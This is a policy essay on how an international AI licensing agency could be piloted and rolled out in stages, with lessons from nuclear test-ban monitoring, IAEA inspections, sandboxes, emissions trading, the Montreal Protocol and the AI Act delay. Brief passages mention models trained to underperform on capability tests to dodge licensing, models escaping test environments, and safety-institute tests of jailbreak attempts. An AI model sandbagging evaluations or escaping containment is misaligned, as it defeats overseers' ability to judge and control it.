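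That gap caused trouble in February 2026, when an American official accused China of conducting a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling the blast by setting it off in a large underground chamber. China denied it. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that the network had recorded two tiny tremors 12 seconds apart that day, and that the treaty's organisation couldn't determine their cause. Floyd (2026) says in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the network detects explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty provides ways to investigate smaller explosions, but nobody can use them until the treaty enters into force.

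The test ban treaty has still not entered into force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine are missing, among them the United States, China, India and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) puts the total number of parties at 179. The United States and China both sent scientists to the group that ran the seismic tests, but the US Senate voted against ratification in October 1999, while the third seismic test was still running in a suburb of Washington. This is a reason to doubt that good results from a pilot will persuade Washington and Beijing to join the licensing agency. The seismic tests greatly weakened the argument that nobody could monitor a ban, but governments had other objections, such as wanting to keep the option of testing.

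Another difference is that earthquakes didn't change during the twenty years the experts worked. If the computation needed for a given AI ability halves every year, it would fall by a factor of about a million over twenty years, and any threshold chosen at the start would be meaningless.

### Looking for traces of secret nuclear work

The IAEA learned much faster because it was an existing organisation trying to improve its own inspections. Its inspectors had mainly checked the nuclear material that governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, it turned out that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme despite a full inspection agreement. In 1993 the IAEA started Programme 93+2, which was supposed to take two years.

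Outside advisers had recommended that states be more transparent. *Implementing Programme 93+2*, a recorded discussion published by the American national laboratory PNNL, describes this advice as very general. The staff then had to work out which information would make a state more transparent. A government could agree to "transparency" and hand over very little, so there was nothing to test until the staff had done this work.

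One of the new methods was environmental sampling. Work with uranium or plutonium sheds tiny particles, which settle on benches, floors and clothing. Laboratories can often tell from these particles what kind of work produced them, even when the government hasn't declared it. Between September 1993 and March 1995, teams tried the method in 11 cooperating countries, mostly near known nuclear plants. They collected water, soil, sediment and vegetation and wiped surfaces with cloths. In March 1994 inspectors attended a workshop at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with lectures and field practice. In the trials, laboratories could measure extremely small traces. Because the plants were known, analysts could also compare their findings with declared activities.

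*The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme*, by Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue, reports that the IAEA's board approved environmental sampling for use from 1996. Sampling began with wipes in enrichment plants and in hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. A successful trial led to a working rule within about a year because inspectors already had access to these buildings and the board didn't have to ask any government for new rights.

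The IAEA explains that it could introduce some improvements under existing agreements but needed additional legal authority for the rest. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text under which states supply more information and give inspectors access to more places. Each state decides whether to accept one. Iran signed a protocol in 2003, applied it without ratifying it, and stopped applying it in 2006. The trials had shown that wiping a bench would reveal secret work, but they gave inspectors no right of access to it.

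They also concentrated on finding traces near places that the IAEA already knew about. Sampling a whole region to find an unknown plant is a different task, and the protocol allows it only after the board has approved procedures for it. Similarly, for AI, it is fairly easy to test whether inspectors can count chips in a known data centre, but Koopmanschap and Barten worry most about chips at undeclared sites.

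The licensing agency's founders could borrow the IAEA's division between measures that fit within existing rights and measures that need new ones. A company can already invite inspectors into its data centre if national law and its customer contracts allow it. Surprise visits to military sites would need a treaty and new laws in each member state. The founders could therefore test the inspectors' methods several years before anyone agreed on surprise visits, and treat good results as evidence only about the methods.

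Using volunteers is a bigger problem for a pilot of the licensing agency than it was for the uranium trials. Uranium dust settles on a bench in the same way in every country, so using 11 cooperative countries did little harm to the chemical results. But their cooperation is almost no evidence of how a government with a secret plant would behave, and most of what the licensing agency needs to know is about behaviour.

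### The scale gap

The *scale gap* is the difference between a rule's effect in a small or voluntary trial and its effect when everyone is bound by it. One of the clearest measurements comes from primary schools in Kenya. In earlier trials in western Kenya and parts of India, pupils' test scores rose when their schools got an extra teacher on a short-term contract. In *Scaling-up Proven Education Interventions*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2012) tested whether the gain would persist when the program expanded to all eight Kenyan provinces, and whether it depended on who ran the program.

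In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) studied contract teachers while the government was introducing them across the country. Chance determined whether an international charity or the government offered the contracts in each school, and the terms were identical. They found that the charity's teachers raised test scores significantly, while the government's teachers had no effect. Differences in the teachers' observable characteristics explained little of the gap.

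The number of schools can't be the whole explanation, since the charity got good results across very different parts of the country. In *Scaling Up What Works*, an earlier version of the study, Bold and colleagues trace the failure to the government's difficulty carrying out the programme and to political reactions that the reform provoked as it grew. The teachers' union, for example, opposed the short contracts. A union has little reason to fight a charity that hires a few dozen people, but a national reform threatens its members' jobs.

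A pilot of the licensing agency could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a foundation pays for it and borrows twenty excellent engineers from universities. They process applications quickly and fairly, and companies cooperate because nothing is at stake. The real agency would have to recruit at the salaries its members agree to pay, and some of those members would try to fill posts with loyal officials. Companies would start lobbying once a refusal could cost them billions.

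A pilot can also make a design look worse than it is, as it would if developers escaped a 12-state trial by moving abroad. An international agency might attract better staff than a trial run by part-time volunteers, and Kenya's experience may not carry over because it is one country with its own political problems. A delegate who discounts every good pilot by, say, half is therefore still guessing. It is better to look for the particular reasons why the full version would differ and to build as many of them as possible into the trial.

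The Kenyan study chose at random who would employ the teachers. Pilots of international rules rarely assign participants at random, so their participants select themselves. Rossi (1987), in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, calls such selection the most likely rival explanation whenever a social programme seems to succeed. People who sign up may have been about to improve anyway, or staff may have picked them for that reason. Rossi's "iron law", based on two decades of American social programmes, is that the expected effect of any large programme is zero. He adds that better-designed studies are more likely to find no effect because they remove selection. He admits that the law is exaggerated, since old-age pensions and Medicare plainly worked, but notes that many of the other proven successes were small pilots.

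Selection could mislead the agency, as another example with invented figures shows. Suppose a rule requires companies to report serious AI incidents. In 12 volunteer states, companies already report 80 per cent of incidents, and the rule raises this to 90. In the other 48 states they report 20 per cent, and the rule would raise this only to 25 because governments there wouldn't enforce it. Comparing the volunteers under the rule with the states outside it would suggest a gain of 70 points. Comparing the volunteers with their own past gives the correct figure for them, 10 points, but their data can't reveal that the gain in the other states would be only 5.

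A pilot may also fail to reveal delays that would appear at full volume. If each application takes one reviewer ten weeks, ten reviewers working 45 weeks a year each can handle 45 applications. In a pilot with 12 applications, they would be idle most of the time and every applicant would get a quick answer. With 200 applications a year, 155 would still be waiting at the end of the first year. The agency could avoid this by employing 45 reviewers, if enough people with the necessary skills were willing to leave their current companies.

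Rossi also describes a kind of trial that suits the agency well, one that measures side effects. When the American government tested guaranteed incomes for poor families, researchers already knew that sending people money would raise their incomes, so they measured whether recipients would work less or divorce more often. The agency's founders can't use a pilot to measure its main benefit, but they can measure side effects such as how often confidential information leaks and whether small companies give up on large runs. The results would help test the critics' forecasts of harm, which are currently as untested as the supporters' forecasts.

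### What regulators learn from sandboxes

National regulators already try out rules in *regulatory sandboxes*, where firms test new products on real customers while the regulator watches, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016, for financial technology, and many countries copied it. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

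In the best-known study of the British sandbox, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) found that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering the sandbox than firms that stayed outside, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by half. The result was similar when they compared firms that entered early with firms that entered later. That comparison is a reasonable answer to Rossi's worry, because the later firms had also applied and been good enough to get in.

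A gain in capital is still a poor guide to what would happen if every firm had to take part. Cornelli and colleagues think that one reason for the gain is that investors learn something about a firm from its participation in the sandbox. If so, part of the benefit may come from standing out, which a certificate can't provide if every firm holds it. A licence for large training runs would have this problem, at least among the companies that train large models, because they would all hold one.

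More importantly, the money that firms raise doesn't show whether the regulator learned anything. The Financial Conduct Authority's own *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) has some better evidence. It gives another measure of the firms' progress, that about 90 per cent of those that finished testing in the first group were moving towards a wider launch. But it also says that banks had refused accounts to some of them, which a regulator could act on and might not have discovered by reading applications. However, the regulator chose which lessons to list, so a reader can't tell how many it missed or what it would have done without the sandbox.

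What officials learn from a sandbox can be measured if they record, before each test, which problems they expect, how likely they think each one is, and which rule they would apply. Someone else would then check the predictions and count the rules that officials changed as a result. If they changed none after 30 tests, either the rules were already very good or the sandbox mainly served firms.

Sandboxes also can't contain every risk. Limiting a payment app to 500 customers limits the damage it can do, but a model that could help somebody design a virus has that ability as soon as the developer has trained it, even in a sandbox, and anyone who steals a copy can use it. If the developer trains a much smaller model instead, the dangerous ability may not appear, and the test won't show how the agency would deal with it. The licensing agency can therefore use a sandbox to try out the paperwork,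 its officials' predictions and the timing of the tests, but the most dangerous runs would be no safer in a sandbox than outside one.

### AI pilots so far

Governments have already run a few small international AI pilots, mostly to find out whether different people measuring the same thing get the same answer.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test AI models for dangerous abilities and faults. In November 2024 the institutes and similar offices of nine countries and the European Union formed an international network. For its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering questions about a text. They intended the exercise mainly as practice for a larger one.

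Singapore led the larger exercise in 2025. Participants tested the safeguards of two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model judged the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The AI judge also performed unevenly across languages, and its judgments sometimes differed from those of the human reviewers.

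This second finding is perhaps more useful to the licensing agency. An agency with 200 applications a year would be tempted to let AI models mark most of the tests. If the automated marker is less reliable in some languages, the agency could approve a model whose safeguards fail in those languages.

A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other, led by Britain, covered cyberattacks. The participants said they were mainly studying problems with how to run the tests, not the results. This was sensible, because agents are hard to test consistently. The outcome can depend on how many attempts the tester allows, which tools the agent has, and whether a website is working that day.

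These exercises resemble the seismic test of 1991 and have some of the same limits. The developers had already released several of the models, so they had no secrets to protect and no reason to obstruct. No result could stop a product, and China doesn't belong to the network. By contrast, the licensing agency would have to test unreleased models partway through training, with billions of dollars depending on the result. But unlike most studies of sandboxes, the joint exercises do provide evidence about the testers.

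The second pilot tested a questionnaire for AI developers. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) then drafted the questionnaire so that developers could report how they follow the code. Between July and September 2024, 20 organisations in ten countries tried it. They asked for clearer terms, less repetition and a better fit with the reports they already write. The OECD revised the questionnaire and opened it for use in February 2025.

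The trial was cheap and quick, and it probably improved the form. It didn't test whether the answers were true, because nobody checked them against the developers' records, and it couldn't show what an unwilling developer would write. Asking only the people who fill in a form how to improve it also creates a bias, because they will usually want it shorter. The organisers could balance this by giving the completed forms to people who would use them, such as a ministry in Kenya or a journalist, and asking what they still couldn't find out.

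Third, researchers built early versions of tools for verifying AI agreements in 2025 and 2026. One approach repeats a small, randomly chosen part of a data centre's work and checks that the result matches what the operator declared. Another estimates a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a signal, since the reply can't travel faster than light. Some groups have worked on devices that record traffic between chips in a form that inspectors can check later without reading the contents. Daley's six narrow tasks are the same kind of work.

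Such tools generally start on a small number of chips, with an operator who wants them to work. The seismic network started the same way, and this is the right order because a tool that fails with a cooperative operator will also fail with a hostile one. But a government that owns the building could open the chips, copy the keys that identify them, or route the signals through a second site. The prototypes will provide evidence about inspection only after a well-funded opposing team has had physical access to the hardware and several months to try to defeat them.

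### A checklist for piloting the licensing agency

Nobody has yet tried the parts of the licensing agency together, with the same staff reviewing applications, testing models and inspecting data centres. If the founders can afford an 18-month pilot with 40 data centres and 40 mock applications, they should arrange the following.

1. Before building anything, write down each question and the answer that would change the treaty. For example, if half the applications take more than 60 days, the drafters will shorten the safety plan. If nobody can name such an answer, the question should be dropped.
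2. Use the staff the agency would really have. Recruit inspectors and reviewers from rival states, at the salaries that members intend to pay.
3. Get some reluctant participants, including at least one company that has opposed licensing in public. The founders can pay for its time. They should also publish who refused and what reason they gave, since refusals are evidence about how the others would behave.
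4. Choose at random wherever possible. Of the 40 data centres, draw 20 for short-notice inspections in the first six months and inspect the rest later. Any difference in costs or leaks during those months is then unlikely to come from the choice of sites.
5. Give every application to two teams that don't talk to each other. If they reach different decisions on 8 of the 40, and each team makes mistakes independently at the same rate *e*, then 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.2, so *e* is about 11 per cent. The founders learn this without knowing which decisions were right. If one person trained both teams, they may share mistakes, and the true rate will be higher.
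6. Hide unlicensed runs for the inspectors to find, mix in innocent sites, and agree in advance how many misses are acceptable.
7. Overload the system on purpose. At 200 applications a year, about 17 would arrive each month, so in one month of the pilot 17 should arrive at once.
8. Rehearse an unclear case, like the tremors of June 2020. Give delegates a file suggesting that a member has probably trained a model in secret, and see how long they take to decide who may ask for an inspection. Their votes won't predict what ministers would do, but the drafters will find out which procedures are missing.
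9. Keep the rules fixed for at least six months at a time. Rossi points out that nobody can rigorously evaluate a programme that keeps changing, because it isn't clear what they are evaluating. If AI progress forces a new threshold, treat the results before and after it as two separate trials.
10. Appoint evaluators who neither run the pilot nor work for the companies in it, and let them publish bad results without the founders' permission.
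11. Decide who keeps the equipment and the trained staff if states reject the treaty. The nuclear test-ban network has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337, by Floyd's count, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests although the treaty was not in force. A register of large data centres could be useful in the same way, even if no state ever agreed to license a training run.

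## Rolling out in stages

A pilot takes place before states decide whether to adopt a design, so its participants have little to lose. A staged rollout begins after states have adopted the design, and it adds members, duties or powers step by step. Its rules bind from the first day. A company that breaks a rule loses its supply of chips, and a government that obeys one gives something up, so the founders see behaviour that no trial run could produce. Mistakes also do real damage, though less than if everything started at once.

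### What can grow from stage to stage

The founders of the licensing agency could start small in four ways.

| What grows | First stage | Later stages | What the first stage can't show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 12 states | 30, then 60 | Whether dangerous runs stop, since developers can move abroad |
| Duties | Register large runs and data centres | Inspections, then licences | What licences cost |
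| Threshold | Licences above 10^28 operations | Licences above 10^27 | How the agency copes with many applications |
| Powers | Publish advice on each run | Refuse licences, then cut off chips | Whether anyone obeys a refusal |

Adding members gradually, as many treaties do, would suit the agency badly because a first stage of 12 states would have the same faults as a 12-state trial. It would be better for all 60 states to join at once, with some given more time to comply. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, works this way. Under a schedule agreed in 1990, developed countries had until 2000 to stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and developing countries had until 2010, according to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, a history by the US Environmental Protection Agency.

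Introducing the agency's duties one at a time raises Elster's problem with packages. In the invented figures for the agency, licences did harm until members also refused chips to offenders. A register is a safer first step because it is useful on its own. Licences and the refusal of chips should then start on the same day.

A high threshold is easy to administer, but the agency learns little from it. If five runs a year exceed 10^28 operations and 200 exceed 10^27, a first threshold of 10^28 would bring in five applications a year, all from companies with plenty of lawyers. Companies also plan for the stage they expect next. A developer that knows the threshold will fall in two years may bring forward a run of 5 × 10^27 operations to avoid needing a licence, and the agency might mistake the resulting burst of large runs for lasting growth.

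### How to write a gate

Founders often promise to move on "when sufficient progress has been made", which lets everyone decide later what they meant. A *gate* is a condition that members fix beforehand and have to meet before the next stage begins. It needs a measure, a judge, a date and a rule for what happens on failure. Here is one for the agency's step from inspections to licences:

- **Measure:** testers hide 30 unlicensed runs, and the inspectors pass if they find at least 28.
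- **Judge:** a panel of nine scientists from states without permanent seats.
- **Date:** the panel reports by 1 March 2029.
- **Result:** if the inspectors pass, licensing starts six months later. If they fail, the testers try again within six months, with new hiding places.

A gate like this will sometimes fail good inspectorates and pass bad ones. An inspectorate that misses 5 per cent of violations in the long run would pass about 81 per cent of the time, and one that misses 20 per cent would pass about 4 per cent of the time. Allowing one retest raises those chances to 96 and 9 per cent, so a second attempt is probably worth having. But if the treaty allowed six attempts, the bad inspectorate would have about a 24 per cent chance of passing at least one.

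Who judges the result matters because people who gain from the next stage will interpret a doubtful result in their own favor. The agency's staff would like more powers, and the council consists of governments with companies to protect. If the next stage needs a two-thirds vote of the 15-member council, six governments can stop it. If it starts automatically after a pass unless two-thirds vote against it, stopping it takes ten. This voting rule has more effect than the measure used to judge the result, though drafters may spend months on the measure and hardly notice this.

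The rule for what happens after a failure also affects how people behave before the deadline. If the present stage continues, anyone who dislikes the next stage has a reason to delay their part of the work. If the next stage starts regardless, a failure can no longer stop the rollout, although the certainty may push people to prepare. If the rollout goes back a stage, this would penalize the states that had already spent money to comply.

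### The European emissions market

In 2005 the European Union started a market in permits to emit carbon dioxide. Each permit covered one tonne, and a factory or power station that emitted less than its allocation could sell its spare permits. The first phase ran until the end of 2007. Governments had to decide how many permits to issue before they had reliable emissions records for each site, and they depended heavily on the companies' own estimates.

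The first verified figures came out in spring 2006. Several governments reported that their 2005 emissions were well below expectations, and the price of a permit fell from 30 euros on 24 April to 11.50 on 2 May (IEMA, *Commission reassures on carbon price crash*, 2006). Ellerman and Buchner found in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* that 2005 emissions were about 4 per cent below the number of permits. A small error had a large effect because permits are worth something only if they are scarce. If companies need 96 permits and hold 100, and the spare ones will soon expire, nobody has to pay much for any. Companies couldn't carry unused permits into 2008, and by late 2007 the price was close to zero.

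A surplus of permits can mean that governments issued too many or that companies cut their emissions because permits were expensive. Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-allocation or abatement?*, examined data for 2005 and 2006 to separate the two explanations. This requires estimating what the companies would have emitted without the market, so the scheme's effect is partly a guess even though every tonne is counted.

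The data did show how much companies emitted, which was a simpler question. A Commission official quoted by IEMA said that the first annual cycle gave regulators a "much better fact-based platform". The Commission used the data to cut the limits governments had proposed for the second phase, 2008 to 2012, and the new total was about 6.5 per cent below 2005 emissions. Governments' plans were due at the end of June 2006, a few weeks after the figures appeared. If the first verified reports had come out three months later, governments would have drawn up their plans for another five years from the old estimates.

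The correction didn't last, because the 2008 financial crisis reduced industrial production and therefore the demand for permits, while the limit stayed the same until 2012. A new surplus of around two billion permits built up. In 2013 the EU replaced the national limits with a single one. Since 2019 a reserve has also held back some permits from sale when the surplus exceeds 833 million. This rule is applied every year and doesn't depend on anyone having forecast the next recession.

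EWEA's *Emissions trading scheme flawed allocation process exposed* (2007) reports the Commission's view that heavy lobbying forced it to be generous at first to get the scheme running at all. EWEA represented the wind industry, which gains from strict limits, but the explanation is plausible. Sometimes a scheme can only start with a weak first stage. The Commission could tighten the limits later partly because the first phase had a fixed end, so nobody could claim that the generous allocation was permanent.

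The lesson for the licensing agency is to measure before setting a limit. Developers could register every run above 10^26 operations for a year, and the council could then choose a threshold knowing how many runs it would cover. The agency should also publish gate results everywhere at the same moment. EWEA notes that even the EU's full data came out on the Friday before the official date of Monday 15 May, and caused confusion. A report that licences were about to begin would move chipmakers' share prices, so governments that saw it early could profit from it or leak it.

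### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol includes a process for revising its controls. Article 6 requires members to review them at least every four years, using expert panels' reports on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost. The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP's) *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London* (1990) records that members adopted new cuts "on the basis of assessments" made under that article. They did the same two years later, as UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen* (1992) shows.

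| Agreement | Limit on CFCs in developed countries | Use allowed in 1994–2003, in years of 1986 use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal, 1987 | 50 per cent below 1986 from 1998 | 6.35 |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 | 2.25 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75 per cent below 1986 from 1994, none from 1996 | 0.5 |

The last column adds up the yearly limits, including the intermediate steps, and leaves out a few small exemptions. In five years the members cut the total they would allow over that decade by more than 90%.

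Under the original treaty, developed countries were not due to begin cutting CFCs until 1993, so the members tightened the schedule twice before the first cuts could have had any effect. They had learned more about the damage to the ozone layer, and that industry could replace CFCs sooner and more cheaply than it had claimed, but very little about the effects of the treaty. A staged rollout can therefore improve an institution's design before anyone knows the institution's effects, provided that knowledge of the problem is growing. The licensing agency's members might likewise tighten the rules after discovering how models escape from test environments, without waiting to see whether licences prevent escapes.

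The treaty also lets members *adjust* the schedule for a substance it already covers, by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus, and the new schedule binds everyone. Adding a new substance takes an *amendment*, which binds only the states that ratify it. UNEP lists five amendments between 1990 and 2016. The agency could likewise let the council move the threshold for everyone, while any new duty, such as inspecting military sites, would bind only the states that agree to it.

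CFCs were easier to regulate than AI. A few companies made most of them, scientists could measure the gases in the air and the ozone above Antarctica, and substitutes existed or soon would. Every early revision made the treaty stricter, so nobody knows whether its members would have loosened the rules as readily if the panels had reported that the danger was smaller than they thought. An agency that may have overestimated a danger also needs to be able to loosen its rules.

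### The AI Act and the 2026 postponement

The European Union is also phasing in its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models followed that August. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for systems such as software that ranks job applicants, and a year later for AI built into regulated products, such as a safety component in a lift.

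The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed replacing these dates with a gate. The Commission would decide when enough technical standards and guidelines were available. The duties would begin 6 months after that decision for systems such as recruitment software and 12 months after for products, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The proposal has every part of a gate: a measure (whether enough standards and guidelines are available), a judge (the Commission), a last date, and a rule for failure (the duties start anyway).

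Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the European Parliament and the governments in the Council both rejected the gate and fixed the start dates at the latest ones the Commission had proposed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied. It postponed the duties by 16 months for recruitment software and similar systems and by 12 months for products.

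The legislators' reason, given in the recitals, was that standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Evidence about the effects of the duties can't have been the reason, because no company had ever had to follow them. The Commission estimated that its whole package would save between 297 and 433 million euros in administrative costs. It also said that no options "could meaningfully" be tested and compared in an impact assessment.

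*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cites communications from the committee that writes the standards, which suggested that the full set might not exist before December 2026, four months after companies would have had to comply. In The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it*, the lawyer Joerg Heidrich calls the delay inevitable because the original deadline was practically impossible to meet.

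The EU was also under a lot of pressure. In February 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, attacked "excessive" European regulation. That July, 46 executives from companies including Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz asked the EU to pause its AI rules for two years (The Star, *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*, 2025). The next day a Commission spokesman said that "there is no stop the clock" (IAPP, *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*). Less than five months later, the Commission proposed the delay. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, denied that this was a retreat and said the supporting tools had to come first (TRT World, *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*).

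Lack of readiness was probably enough to cause some delay without any lobbying, but it doesn't obviously explain the length of the delay. If the standards had been complete in December 2026 and the Commission had confirmed this at once, the duties for recruitment software would have begun in June 2027 under the rejected gate, six months earlier than under the fixed dates. The duties for products would have begun about eight months earlier. The extra months gave companies certainty, which is worth something, and may also have been a concession. We can't tell from public documents how much each reason mattered. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, is also unhappy with the result and writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

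Postponement can also make people doubt the next deadline. Suppose a company can prepare early for 4 million euros, or wait and pay nothing if the deadline moves and 10 million for a rushed job if it holds. It should prepare early only if it thinks the deadline has more than a 40 per cent chance of holding. After one delay, many companies may put the chance lower, and if they all wait, hardly any will be ready, which is a reason for a second delay. The licensing agency would be even more exposed, because governments could be late on purpose. Drafters can reduce the danger by penalising lateness. For example, a state that hasn't appointed its inspectors by the deadline might lose its council vote until it does.

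### Making revision routine

The emissions market and the AI Act use revision as a repair, but a school of thought called *experimentalist governance* treats it as the normal way to make rules. Its starting point is *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (Dorf and Sabel, 1998), which argues that national affairs are too complex, varied and changeable for laws that settle most cases in advance. In the system it proposes, local bodies are largely free to set goals and choose how to reach them, but they must report what happens. A central agency compares the reports and turns the best results into a minimum standard for everyone, and then the cycle begins again. Dorf and Sabel found early forms of this system in community policing, military procurement and the regulation of nuclear power plants.

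The legal scholar Gráinne de Búrca, with Keohane and Sabel, applied the idea to international institutions in *Global Experimentalist Governance* (2014). In their model, governments agree on a broad goal, leave the methods to those who know local conditions, review each other's results, and regularly revise both goals and methods. The Montreal Protocol is one of their cases. They also stress the usefulness of a *penalty default*, an outcome so unattractive that all parties would rather cooperate than fall back on it.

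This approach could replace much of the licensing agency's guesswork. Members could require every developer to check its models partway through training but let each choose its method, rather than prescribe one safety plan in the treaty. Suppose five developers use five methods, and testers plant the same ten faults in each developer's model. If one method finds nine faults and the others find between two and five, the agency can require everyone to find at least seven the next year, without ever having to forecast which method was best. This also answers part of Buchanan and Keohane's worry about goals, because outsiders could regularly challenge those goals.

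The approach works best when there are many participants and mistakes are bearable. Chicago, for example, can try different kinds of policing in different districts and learn from the ones that fail. But perhaps only ten companies in the world will train models above the threshold, and they are rivals who would hate to share their methods. A single mistake might also be the catastrophe that the agency exists to prevent. The nuclear industry offers some hope, since American operators set up an institute after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 to inspect each other's plants and share reports of mishaps. But they already knew fairly well which mishaps could lead to a meltdown, and nobody has comparable knowledge about AI.

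Dorf and Sabel think means and ends can't be neatly separated, so experiments with methods will gradually change the goals too. This is a further difficulty for treaties. Citizens of one country may welcome new goals, since they can vote on the changes, but a government that gave up its secret programme in order to prevent catastrophes would feel cheated if the agency drifted into protecting its members' markets.

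### Learning too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that threatens any attempt to learn by stages. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so much a part of ordinary life that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could have kept cars out of its centre with a few by-laws, but nobody knew what traffic would do to the city. By the time the effects were clear, the suburbs, the shops and many jobs depended on cars.

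Institutions have the same problem. In its first year the licensing agency would have 50 staff in a rented office and would be easy to close, but it would not yet have done anything to judge it by. By its tenth year it might employ 3,000 people, chipmakers would have built its checks into their factories, and licensed companies would fight for a system that kept competitors out. Stages help only if the ones that show whether the agency works come before the ones that make it hard to close. That order is possible for testing inspections, but probably not for calming a race between great powers, since that effect depends on all of the agency's powers being in force.

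Stages also take time, which adds risk when the danger is high. The earlier invented rates were a 2 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe without the agency and 1 per cent with it. At those rates, if three two-year stages bring no benefit until all are complete, the chance of a catastrophe during the rollout is 11.4 per cent, against 5.9 per cent if the full agency had started at once. The rollout would add about 5.6 percentage points of risk. If both yearly rates were a hundred times smaller, it would add less than 0.06 points. So people who think the danger is great will see gates as dispensable, while people who think it slight will see them as the main safeguard against a bad institution.

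Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he recommended choosing options that are easy to correct and keeping them that way. For the agency, that might mean hiring inspectors on five-year contracts and renting laboratories. It would also mean refusing to let any company's business depend on holding a licence that others can't get. These measures cost money, and good inspectors may prefer permanent jobs.

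### When the technology outruns the stage

AI changes during every stage of a rollout, whereas ozone chemistry stayed the same while the Montreal panels studied it. One way to measure AI progress is the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every four months. Over a two-year stage it would double six times, a 64-fold increase. If models could complete eight-hour tasks when the stage began, their successors could complete 512-hour tasks when it ended, or nearly 13 weeks of full-time work.

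| Length of stage | Growth if the length doubles every four months |
| --- | --- |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold |
| 1 year | 8-fold |
| 2 years | 64-fold |
| 3 years | 512-fold |

If the evaluators take six months to write their report after a two-year stage, the council will decide about systems 181 times as capable, by this measure, as the ones the agency dealt with at the start. Growth could slow down, and a task 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous. But the council would still be relying on evidence about an older technology, and a safety plan that was enough for a model that works for a day may be useless for one that works unsupervised for three months.

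Some evidence ages much more slowly than this because it depends on people and buildings, such as whether inspectors can get into a data centre without a week of argument, whether two review teams reach the same decision, and whether a government hands over the files it promised. Two-year-old results on these questions would still be useful, unlike results on whether particular tests catch dangerous abilities. Members could therefore use long stages to study these questions and review the tests every few months. Shorter stages would give the reviewers fewer decisions to learn from, only 100 in six months at 200 applications a year.

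### Tying gates to capabilities

A fair reply is that members can tie a gate to what models can do instead of to a date. Licensing might begin when any tested model can complete tasks of a certain length, whether that happens in 2028 or 2035. If progress is fast, the rules take effect early, and if it stalls, nobody has to comply with rules they don't need. The Call for Control of September 2026 also refers to capability thresholds.

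The gate has to be set well below the dangerous level, because governments need time to act. Suppose experts think the serious danger begins with tasks of 160 hours, about a month's work, and the agency needs nine months to bring licences into force. With a doubling time of four months, the length grows by a factor of 2^(9/4) = 4.76 in nine months, so the gate should open at 160 / 4.76, or about 34 hours. If the doubling time turned out to be three months, it should open at 20 hours. With a four-month doubling time, an error of a factor of two in measuring the length would open the gate four months too early or too late.

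Capability gates also create a new way to cheat. A company that wants to avoid licensing could train its model to do badly on the agency's test, or release a weaker version and keep the strong one for itself. To detect this, the agency's testers would need access to the full model and permission to train it further, which companies will resist. Testing models in member countries also wouldn't show what models in countries outside the treaty can do.

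A capability gate also can't make the inspectors ready. The members therefore need two conditions, one for when the next stage becomes necessary and one for whether the agency can carry it out, and they have to decide what happens if the first arrives before the second. Here is one possible schedule:

| Stage | What begins | Condition for starting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Developers register runs above 10^26 operations, and states list data centres above 100 megawatts | The treaty enters into force |
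| 2 | Inspectors count chips at short notice | The register includes 95 per cent of the large sites that outside researchers have found |
| 3 | Licences above 10^27 operations, with refusal of chips to offenders | A tested model reaches 34-hour tasks, and inspectors find 28 of 30 planted runs |

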